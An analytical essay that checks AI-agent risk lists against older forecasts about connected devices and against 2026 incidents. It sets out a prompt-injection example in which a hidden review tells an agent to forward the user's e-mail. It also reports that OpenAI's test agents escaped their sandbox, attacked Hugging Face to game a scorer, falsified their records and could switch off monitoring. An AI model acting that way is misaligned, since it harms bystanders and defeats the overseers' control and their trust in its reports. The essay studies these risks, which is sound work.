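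Some of the patterns have support beyond the table. Even without the Mirai case, economic reasoning suggests that buyers and sellers have little incentive to protect distant strangers, and that attackers have good reason to reuse whatever is easy to repeat. Security researchers tend to treat the attacker as an outsider, so we would expect them to overlook the person with the password. The contrast between Deutsche Telekom and the camera makers supports the pattern about responsibility. The patterns about abandoned products and harms that move between devices have no comparable support and deserve less weight.

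All six patterns are therefore hypotheses, which can suggest questions to ask of a new forecast but can't be used to estimate probabilities. A fair test needs forecasts by other people about another technology, with the patterns fixed beforehand. The published risk lists for AI agents could be used for this test. If they deal fully with distant strangers, controlling partners and abandoned services, the gaps were specific to the forecasters of pervasive computing and may not recur.

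## What published risk lists for AI agents cover

Researchers, companies and governments have published many lists of what could go wrong with AI agents. This section applies the six patterns to these lists, using the same wording as before.

### From broad warnings to specialised lists

Alan Chan and colleagues published *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* in 2023, when few products could act by themselves. They described four properties that a system can have to varying degrees: people tell it what to achieve but not how, its actions affect the world with no human step in between, it pursues a goal, and it plans far ahead. They expected many of the harms to be delayed, to spread through society and to fall on marginalised people. They also insisted that calling a system "agentic" does not relieve its makers of responsibility.

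A year later Iason Gabriel and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, wrote *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They treated an assistant as misaligned if it serves its user at society's expense, or its developer at the user's expense. They also warned developers not to let people become materially dependent on an assistant without an adequate commitment to their needs. That warning comes close to predicting server closure, and it appeared before most of today's agents were on sale.

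Later work has mostly been narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) omits bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of what AI can do. Specialising is reasonable, and other bodies still study those subjects. But surveillance by companies was among the harms that the older forecasters described best, and the latest edition contains little about it.

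### Whom each list sets out to protect

Like the Swiss study of health and the environment, the lists for agents reflect the questions their sponsors asked.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is written for governments. Yoshua Bengio led a writing team of more than 30 people, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The team sorted risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and deliberately did not rank them. The first risk listed is criminal use of AI-generated content, such as cloned voices and sexual deepfakes. Agents appear mainly under malfunctions, because people have fewer chances to intervene before an agent's mistake does harm.

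OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance for programmers, wrote for organisations that use agents. OWASP (2025) gathered contributions from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, and reviewers from bodies such as the European Commission and the US standards agency NIST checked the result. The project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present these entries:

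1. *Goal hijack*: planted content changes what the agent is trying to do.
2. *Tool misuse*: the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives ambiguous requests, excessive permissions and poisoned inputs as causes.
3. *Identity and privilege abuse*: leaked credentials let the agent act far outside its intended role.
4. *Supply chain*: someone tampers with a component that the agent loads while running.
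5. *Unexpected code execution*: a request in ordinary language ends up running an attacker's program.
6. *Memory poisoning*: false information in the agent's memory affects its behaviour long afterwards.
7. *Insecure communication*: forged messages mislead a group of agents.
8. *Cascading failures*: one false signal passes through a chain of automated steps and grows more damaging.
9. *Exploited trust*: a confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.
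10. *Rogue agents*: the agent pursues aims of its own and hides what it is doing.

Many of the people who praised the list in OWASP's press release work for companies that sell security products to businesses. This doesn't make the entries wrong, but they describe the business as the victim.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework resembles the Swiss risk filter. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself meet these criteria. Unlike the Swiss team, OpenAI judges severity, but its threshold is so high that a man who uses an agent to control his wife can never meet it. Many such cases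 would count only if somebody added them up. OpenAI examines other problems separately, and its tests of ChatGPT Agent also covered fabricated information and fairness.

Lewis Hammond and colleagues wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) because other surveys mostly consider one system at a time. They distinguish agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate, agents whose goals conflict, and agents that collude against someone else's interests. Their example of collusion is pricing software used by German petrol stations. Economists found that profit margins rose where neighbouring competitors had both adopted the software, so drivers who had neither bought nor used it paid more.

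The last of the five documents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), records facts about products and does not rank risks. It has 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents, filled in from public information and corrections from the companies. Only four companies sent substantive comments. The fields amount to a list of what a buyer or regulator should be able to find out, such as whether the agent has a stop button and whether outsiders have tested it.

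### Prompt injection

OWASP's entry on goal hijack mainly concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants text in what an agent reads and the agent then treats that text as an instruction. Suppose a woman asks an agent with access to her e-mail to book a hotel:

1. The agent opens a page of hotel reviews.
2. One review contains an order, in white letters on a white background, to forward the reader's recent messages to an outside address.
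3. The agent's model receives her request and the review as text, and has no fully dependable way to tell whose orders count.
4. If it follows the planted order, it sends the messages with the access she gave it.
5. It then books the hotel, and she notices nothing.

The difficulty, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains it, is that the hostile text arrives in material that neither the user nor the developer controls. Filters help, but attackers can repeat the trick cheaply. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of planted orders. An attacker who gets one onto a page that 100,000 agents read would still succeed about 1,000 times. An agent that meets 100 such pages, with the same independent chance each time, will obey at least one order with a probability of

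1 − 0.99^100

or about 63 per cent.

Attacks are probably easier to repeat because so many products use the same underlying models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they studied depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Deceptive wording that works on one product may therefore work on others. Similarly, a few types of device accounted for most of the machines that Cui and Stolfo could have taken over in 2010.

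Restricting what an agent may do is more reliable than trying to recognise every malicious sentence, because an agent that cannot send e-mail cannot leak messages that way. Such restrictions also make the agent less useful. Staufer's team found documented tool restrictions for 8 of the 30 products and documented defences against prompt injection for 7.

### Checking the lists against the six patterns

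In the table, "developed" means that a document explains how the harm arises or who bears it. "In passing" means that the document mentions the harm but explains neither. "Absent" means that the harm is not in the document's headings or its main account of the risks. One of the longer documents could still mention the harm briefly elsewhere, in which case its entry should be "in passing".

| List | Distant strangers | Control within a household | Abandoned services | Easily repeated attacks | Harm by an unguarded route | Nobody with a duty or reason to act |
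|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Developed | In passing | Absent | Developed | Developed | Developed |
| OWASP Top 10 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Developed | In passing | In passing |
| AI Agent Index | Developed | Absent | In passing | In passing | Developed | Developed |
| Multi-Agent Risks | Developed | Absent | Absent | Developed | Developed | In passing |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Developed | Absent | Absent | Developed | In passing | In passing |

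Harm to people who don't use the product gets much more attention in these lists than it did before 2015. Bengio's team wrote that many harms fall on third parties and that companies may therefore invest too little in preventing them, the same incentive problem that produced insecure cameras. Staufer's team looked at website owners, who have to deal with agents whose developers they may never have heard of. Six of the 30 products they examined make their traffic look like an ordinary person's browser, and 21 have no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that websites can verify where they came from. OWASP's list is the exception to this wider focus, and Keren Katz, one of its leaders, described the task as "effectively protecting a company against Agentic AI".

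None of the five lists examines in detail the danger of one person controlling another at home. Bengio's team noted that sexual deepfakes "are also used in intimate partner abuse", but making a deepfake doesn't require access to anybody's agent. OWASP's nearest entry concerns leaked credentials, though an abusive partner often set up the account and so already has them. Asking the user to approve risky actions doesn't help if the user is the abuser.

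The lists also give little coverage to abandoned services. Staufer and colleagues mentioned "pricing changes, service outages, and safety regressions" as dangers of relying on a few models, but did not examine what happens to a customer whose agent shuts down permanently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses single points of failure, but as faults that spread between applications. OWASP's supply-chain entry covers components that attackers poison, but not components that their makers stop maintaining.

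Two lists describe precautions that a risk can bypass. Some governments decide which models need stricter rules by the amount of computing used to train them. Bengio's team pointed out that developers can now also make a model more capable by using more computing when it answers a question. Staufer's team found that only four of the 30 products had safety evaluations of the agent itself. Developers more often test the underlying model, and those tests can miss behaviour that comes from an agent's tools and memory. Shops left a similar gap when they removed radio tags but kept tracking phones.

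Published risk lists also cover divided responsibility. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a tool that customers use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model, so neither fully understands what happened when something goes wrong. OpenAI's framework shows how competition weakens the motive to act, because OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

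Each omission is reasonable given the list's purpose. Nobody would expect a company's security team to study marriages, or a framework for catastrophes to cover cancelled subscriptions. But no sponsor of pervasive computing asked about the household either, so hardly anybody designed for it.

### What other research adds

Some dangers missing from these lists are well known elsewhere, and harm to third parties is the clearest example. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who also worked on the AI Agent Index, argued that agents should take account of people other than their users. He also compared AI agents with human ones, such as lawyers and brokers. People who hire a human agent worry that the agent knows more than they do, exceeds its authority or serves someone else. Kolt argued that the usual safeguards, such as incentives and monitoring, may work badly on software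 that acts very quickly and in ways its user can't follow.

Liability law covers some of these harms. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets any injured person claim, including one who never bought it. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy, so a stranger whose small business lost a week's sales because agents overwhelmed its website couldn't claim under it. In 2025 the European Commission also dropped a separate proposal on AI liability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the wider problem as unresolved, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to one design choice and responsibility is spread among the model's developer, the application's builder,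 the business that deploys it and the user.

Jonathan Zittrain, whose 2008 book anticipated much about the control of products after they are sold, returned to the subject in *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, a 2024 article in *The Atlantic*. He feared that people would start agents and forget about them, and that the agents would keep running after they were no longer needed. This reverses the problem of the abandoned thermostat, because the owner stops paying attention while the service continues.

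Lock-in may be stronger with agents than with light switches. An agent that has worked for someone for two years has learned which invoices to query and which relatives to answer first. European data protection law lets people transfer the personal data they gave one company to another. But the authorities' 2017 guidance excludes conclusions the first company has drawn from that data, which may be the most valuable part for an agent. A customer could take every old message and still have to teach a new agent from the beginning. Even a complete transfer would help only if another company offered an agent that could use the data.

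Research on phones and household devices is still the best guide to how agents could be used for abuse at home. In an invented example, a couple shares one agent, which the husband set up and connected to the family's mail, calendar, bank and car. He would have had to watch a doorbell's recordings to follow his wife's movements, but he can ask the agent every evening where she went, whom she wrote to and what she spent. He could also tell it to decline invitations in her name. He would need no more skill than the "UI-bound" abusers whom Freed and colleagues described.

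Slupska and Tanczer examine a smart lock by starting with the people in the home, and the same method would work for this agent. It would raise questions that none of the five lists develops, such as whether each adult can see what the others have asked, and how someone can leave the arrangement without alerting the person who controls it. A full record of requests, like a doorbell's log, could help either the person leaving or the person in control.

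### More preparation, with limits

Society is in several ways better prepared for agents than it was for connected devices. Far more people study the risks, and they started earlier in the technology's spread. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025. Developers of the leading models test them for dangerous abilities before release, whereas few makers of connected cameras tested password security before selling them. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and China and the G7 also have frameworks. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates an international research agenda after only a year, partly because agents had become more capable and more widely used.

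The public can see less of this work than the number of frameworks suggests. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 products and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56 per cent. Companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25 products, and Staufer and colleagues found no information on outside testing for 23. Some companies may have run tests without publishing the results. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found plenty of information on what agents could do and little on their safety. The two editions of the index used different criteria to choose products, so comparing them can't show a trend.

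Incident databases are an advance, since nobody kept a comparable public record of harm from connected devices in 2005. However, the OECD's monitor draws on news reports, so like SWAMI's "reality check", it can miss harms that victims don't report. Embarrassment and fear of further harm keep some victims of AI-enabled fraud from reporting it, and people who live with an abuser have stronger reasons to stay silent. A database with few entries on household abuse would therefore be weak evidence that such abuse is rare.

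Forecasts about agents also become outdated quickly. In February 2026 Bengio's team judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel based this on a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because they define loss of control differently. Bengio's team meant that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, whereas the panel meant any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Anyone who later scores these forecasts will first have to choose a definition.

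Naming a risk also doesn't make anyone act on it. The panel's most immediate lesson from the break-in was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, though they were hardly new. Prompt injection has been prominent in OWASP's guidance for years, yet it was still the main cause of agents' security failures in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The 2026 edition of OWASP's survey of agent security cited documented flaws or breaches for nearly every category, whereas the 2025 edition had described plausible threats.

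## What incidents with deployed AI agents show

Large numbers of people began giving AI agents access to their e-mail and money only in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse, an agent that sends e-mails, books travel and shops for its user, on 8 September. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that a quarter of them used it daily, that shopping was the most common use, and that the average purchase was over $200. Many people who set up an agent rarely use it. *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* (The Information) reports that, a few weeks after the launch, Meta's internal data showed just over 3 million people giving Muse at least one instruction a week.

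OpenAI launched a rival called Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened Dots to those paying $20, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can act before the user asks. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

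These errands require a great deal of access. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, states that Muse can connect to e-mail and calendars, and makes purchases through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts. *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg said Muse can't read the passwords and card numbers it uses, and promised an option that would keep even Meta out. The security researcher Patrick Wardle still advised against installing Muse, because malicious software on a user's computer could take over the agent unnoticed.

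With this many users, even rare mistakes add up. If 2.5 million people each gave an agent one task a day, and one task in 100,000 harmed somebody else, there would be 25 cases of harm a day.

### An attack that nobody ordered

The best-documented harm to outsiders came from agents that no customer was using. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. Agents in the test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Together with the companies' announcements, it gives this sequence:

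1. On 8 July OpenAI launches tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.
2. That evening one of them sets up a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually exchange more than 70,000 messages and files on it.
3. On 11 July agents begin to attack Hugging Face. About 700 take part.
4. On 12 July the attack winds down, after many of the agents' runs end.
5. On 16 July Hugging Face announces that AI agents have broken in. It doesn't know whose they are.
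6. On 21 July OpenAI announces that they were its own.

Many of the agents had received tasks that a mistake had made impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that hundreds of agents broke into another company mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Their plans assumed that they had to get around a check on whether they had solved each task in the intended way. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built that check.

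METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Its counts are estimates because it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Hugging Face bore most of the known damage. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens. When its staff gave records of the attack to leading commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to use a Chinese model on their own computers instead.

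The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that this figure covers only customers' content, and that the agents also reached an internal database, secret credentials and some source code. Another outsider, a customer of the hosting company Modal, had left a program unprotected online. The agents used it as a base for the attack, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models that other people download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further.

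California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into informational websites and foreign government databases of health information. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem, and pointed to the company's published investigations and stronger safeguards. No court has yet tested the state's claims.

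Agents are therefore already harming bystanders, although the proven case comes from a developer's experiments, not a product like Muse. As with Mirai, the people running the machines didn't notice. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Mirai's operators wanted to knock websites offline, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

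That also made the attack hard to recognise. In its first announcement, Hugging Face compared it to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting, and left open whether the attacker had stripped the safeguards from a commercial model. The industry had correctly forecast that AI agents would carry out attacks, but had assumed that a person would be using them. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet but left them a service for installing software, and they got out through it. This is a second clear case, after the radio tags in shops, of harm arriving by a route that a precaution didn't cover.

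### Faults that are easy to repeat

The closest equivalent of the factory password is an agent that its owner has left open to the internet. OpenClaw is free software that people run on their computers and connect to their messages, files and accounts. In January 2026, when it was still called Clawdbot, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of its control panels through a search engine for internet-connected machines, and some let in anyone who connected. The program trusted connections from the owner's computer, and a common way of putting it online made every connection appear to come from there.

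Such a panel can give an intruder more than the pictures and internet connection available from a hijacked camera. An agent may hold private conversations and credentials for several other services, and the intruder can give it orders, which it will carry out with the owner's permissions. The harm falls first on the owner, who therefore has more reason to fix the fault than the owner of a camera infected with Mirai.

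Easily repeated faults are already happening, but there is much less evidence of damage than of exposure. Later scans found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach, but their control panels may still have required a password. Prompt injection is probably the larger danger for Muse and Dots, because their users have no control panel to leave open.

An owner can reduce the damage by giving the agent less access. Someone who wants help with a calendar doesn't need to connect a bank account, but the agents' makers advertise errands that need both. Excessive permissions are harder to correct than a factory password because removing a permission takes away something the agent could do, while a device works just as well after its password is changed.

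### Retired models and changed terms

OpenAI released its first consumer agent, Operator, in January 2025 and closed it that August. Customers lost little, since OpenAI had moved Operator's functions into a more capable product. Many people were more upset when OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same month. It brought the model back for paying customers within days and finally withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. GPT-4o was a conversational model, not an agent, but the protests showed that people don't always accept a newer model as a replacement for one they are used to.

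Customers of Humane, a start-up that sold a wearable assistant called the AI Pin for $699, did worse. Humane switched off its servers in February 2025, less than a year after the first deliveries, and refunded only devices shipped in the previous 90 days. Like Insteon's hubs, the pins were not faulty, but the company could no longer pay for the service they relied on.

Running costs are a bigger problem for agents than they were for light switches. OpenAI describes Dots as "compute-heavy" and expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, according to reports that Forlini cites. Meta also finds Muse expensive to run, but it made $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter and can support a loss-making service for years. A sudden closure is more likely at start-ups that sell only agents.

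So far the most visible price change has favoured customers. Access to Dots fell from $100 to $20 a month in about two months, partly because OpenAI sent tasks to cheaper models. OpenAI says that one of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on its own test of demanding everyday tasks. An agent that handled a customer's invoices well in October may have been running on a different model in November. Most customers will be better off, but those who had learned which errands they could trust the agent with have to relearn what it does reliably.

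Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and charge businesses when it helps them make a sale. Consumers could benefit from a free agent, but Osmonbekov notes that Meta would also gain influence over which sellers they find. A fee gives Meta a reason to prefer a shop that pays it over a cheaper one that doesn't. In 2003 Bohn and colleagues feared products that stopped being "loyal" to their users, and an agent that favored paying shops would be a clear example. There is no evidence that Muse recommends worse purchases because of the fees, which Meta only announced in October.

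Other companies can also make an agent less useful. Amazon blocked Muse from its website and told users that "unauthorized AI" broke its terms. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a common standard for agents and shops. If enough sellers adopt it, the standard could let agents work across different shops, much as Matter lets light bulbs work with different companies' smart-home systems.

Lock-in is harder to document. OpenAI promotes Dots as assistants that learn what matters to people and how they like things done, so leaving gets harder with use. Some rivals try to make switching easier. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can import a written summary of what another assistant remembers. The summary might record that a user prefers morning flights, but the new agent would still need access to every account, and the user would have to learn what mistakes it makes.

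Lawful business decisions therefore get two ratings. Retirements and model changes are *already happening*, mostly with mild effects. Serious loss through lock-in is *plausible without evidence*, because the main products are only about three months old and few people have used one long enough to find it hard to leave.

### Partners and employers

There seems to be no published case of a partner using a personal agent to monitor or control someone, and none of the incidents above involves an employer using one against an employee. Both harms are *plausible without evidence*.

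It is too early to conclude much about partners from this absence. Connected thermostats and cameras were on sale by 2014, but the most detailed interviews about their use in abusive homes appeared in 2023. Muse went on sale in September. The clinics that already check survivors' phones for unfamiliar logins could find out sooner whether partners are misusing agents by also asking which agents have access to a client's accounts.

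Zuckerberg's promised option to keep Meta out would not help in such a home, because a man who knows his wife's password could open the agent as her. Agents might also help some survivors, provided their partners can't see the agents. One user reported that Muse had found and cancelled forgotten subscriptions, and the same ability could reveal which accounts a former partner still pays for or controls.

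Employers can get this information more easily. OpenAI has switched Dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, its service for large organisations, and it offers these customers tools for retrieving their staff's conversations. Banks and other regulated businesses need such records, but a manager could also read them to find out who had been looking for another job. This is the less surprising of the two dangers, because Weiser feared this kind of employer in 1991 and companies have had access to staff e-mail for decades. An agent's records would mainly give employers more detail, because people tell the agent what they want and why.

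### Where the comparison fails

Agents differ from connected devices in four ways that matter here, and each makes some of the old patterns a better guide and others a worse one:

| Difference | Strengthens | Weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose their own actions | Harm to distant strangers; harm by an unguarded route | Control within a household, if agents refuse to help |
| Companies update them centrally | Loss through abandoned or changed services | Attacks that are easy to repeat |
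| A few companies supply most of them | Attacks that are easy to repeat; lock-in | Nobody with a duty or reason to act |
| They change within months | Harm by an unguarded route | Loss through abandoned services |

The most important difference between agents and earlier devices is that agents choose their own actions. People with heart implants are probably protected by attackers' lack of motive to harm them, but this gives much less protection against an agent, which may harm an outsider as a step towards an ordinary goal such as passing a test. An agent's ability to choose could also protect people. A developer could train it to refuse when a man asks for a nightly report on his wife's movements, whereas a doorbell camera shows its recordings to anyone with the password. The refusal wouldn't be reliable, because the man may say that he is worried about her.

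Central updates should get faults fixed sooner, because OpenAI can change every customer's agent in a day. They don't help people who run OpenClaw themselves and never install the new version. Central updates also let a company remove a function from everyone at once, which makes the pattern of abandoned services more relevant.

The number of suppliers matters most for responsibility. The main competitors include Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, with Grok Bot, according to The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse*. California knew whom to sue within months of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also had strong reasons to prevent the attack, since its agents had compromised its own systems too. The idea that nobody has a duty or reason to act is therefore a *weak analogy* for the large developers. California would disagree in part, because it alleges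 that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. But a company that did so had reasons to act and weighed them badly, and different penalties might change its decisions. A volunteer who gives away agent software is more like the old camera makers.

Rapid change makes losing a product less harmful, but it also makes precautions go out of date sooner. A household expects an oven to last 12 years and loses a good deal if its app closes after five. A person who replaces an agent every year loses less, unless it holds years of memories. However, a customer can learn little about the model that runs Dots in December from a safety test of the one that ran it in October.

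Some risks have no counterpart in pervasive computing. Hijacked cameras attack together because someone orders them to, but OpenAI's agents organised themselves, and one assigned work to hundreds of others. They also worked on falsifying the records of what they had done. METR found successful falsification in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, always on a small scale. According to Boone, California adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could switch off monitoring. A log that names every user and that nobody can delete would have been a good safeguard for a doorbell, but it is a much weaker one for an agent unless the agent can't write to it.

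The comparison also doesn't cover the largest dangers that researchers associate with agents, such as a permanent loss of human control. Thirty-five years of experience with devices like thermostats and televisions provides no evidence about how likely that is.

### Who bears the loss

When an agent harms an outsider, the outsider usually pays first. Hugging Face had to repair its own systems, and California's suit may not reimburse it. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, restitution of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the penalties would come to

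80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

or about what METR spent in free credits on investigating. A court could count far more violations, for instance one for every customer whom OpenAI misled, but civil penalties go to public authorities in any case.

Hugging Face could bring its own claim, most obviously for negligence. It would have to prove that OpenAI was careless and that the carelessness caused its loss. American courts often refuse such claims when a stranger to the defendant has lost only money. The main American computer-crime law requires intentional access, which makes it difficult to apply when software breaks in without its operator's knowledge. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 for negligence, public nuisance and strict liability. Strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness, and a ruling that it applies to a chatbot would also help people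 whom agents harm.

Users generally pay for their own agent's mistakes. Under laws in nearly every American state, an automated program can make a binding contract that no person has reviewed, which partly answers the question Bohn and colleagues left open about automatic purchases. Someone whose agent books the wrong flight therefore depends mainly on the airline's refund policy. Federal payment rules protect consumers against bank transfers they didn't authorise, but usually not against transfers made by someone they gave access to the account. Regulators wrote that exception with relatives and acquaintances in mind, and it is unsettled how it applies to an agent that misunderstood its instructions.

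The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make it easier to sue AI developers. It would treat AI systems as products, so injured people could claim for a defective design or a missing warning without first having to argue that software is a product.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which likewise treats software as a product, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It holds companies responsible for defects they introduce in later updates, which suits agents that change every month. But only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The directive also exempts free open-source software that its developers supply outside any business, so many people harmed through a self-hosted agent would have no manufacturer to sue.

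The directive's rules on evidence may matter more than either limit. OpenAI held nearly all the records of what its agents had done, and California complains that the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. An individual would be even less likely to get such records. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.
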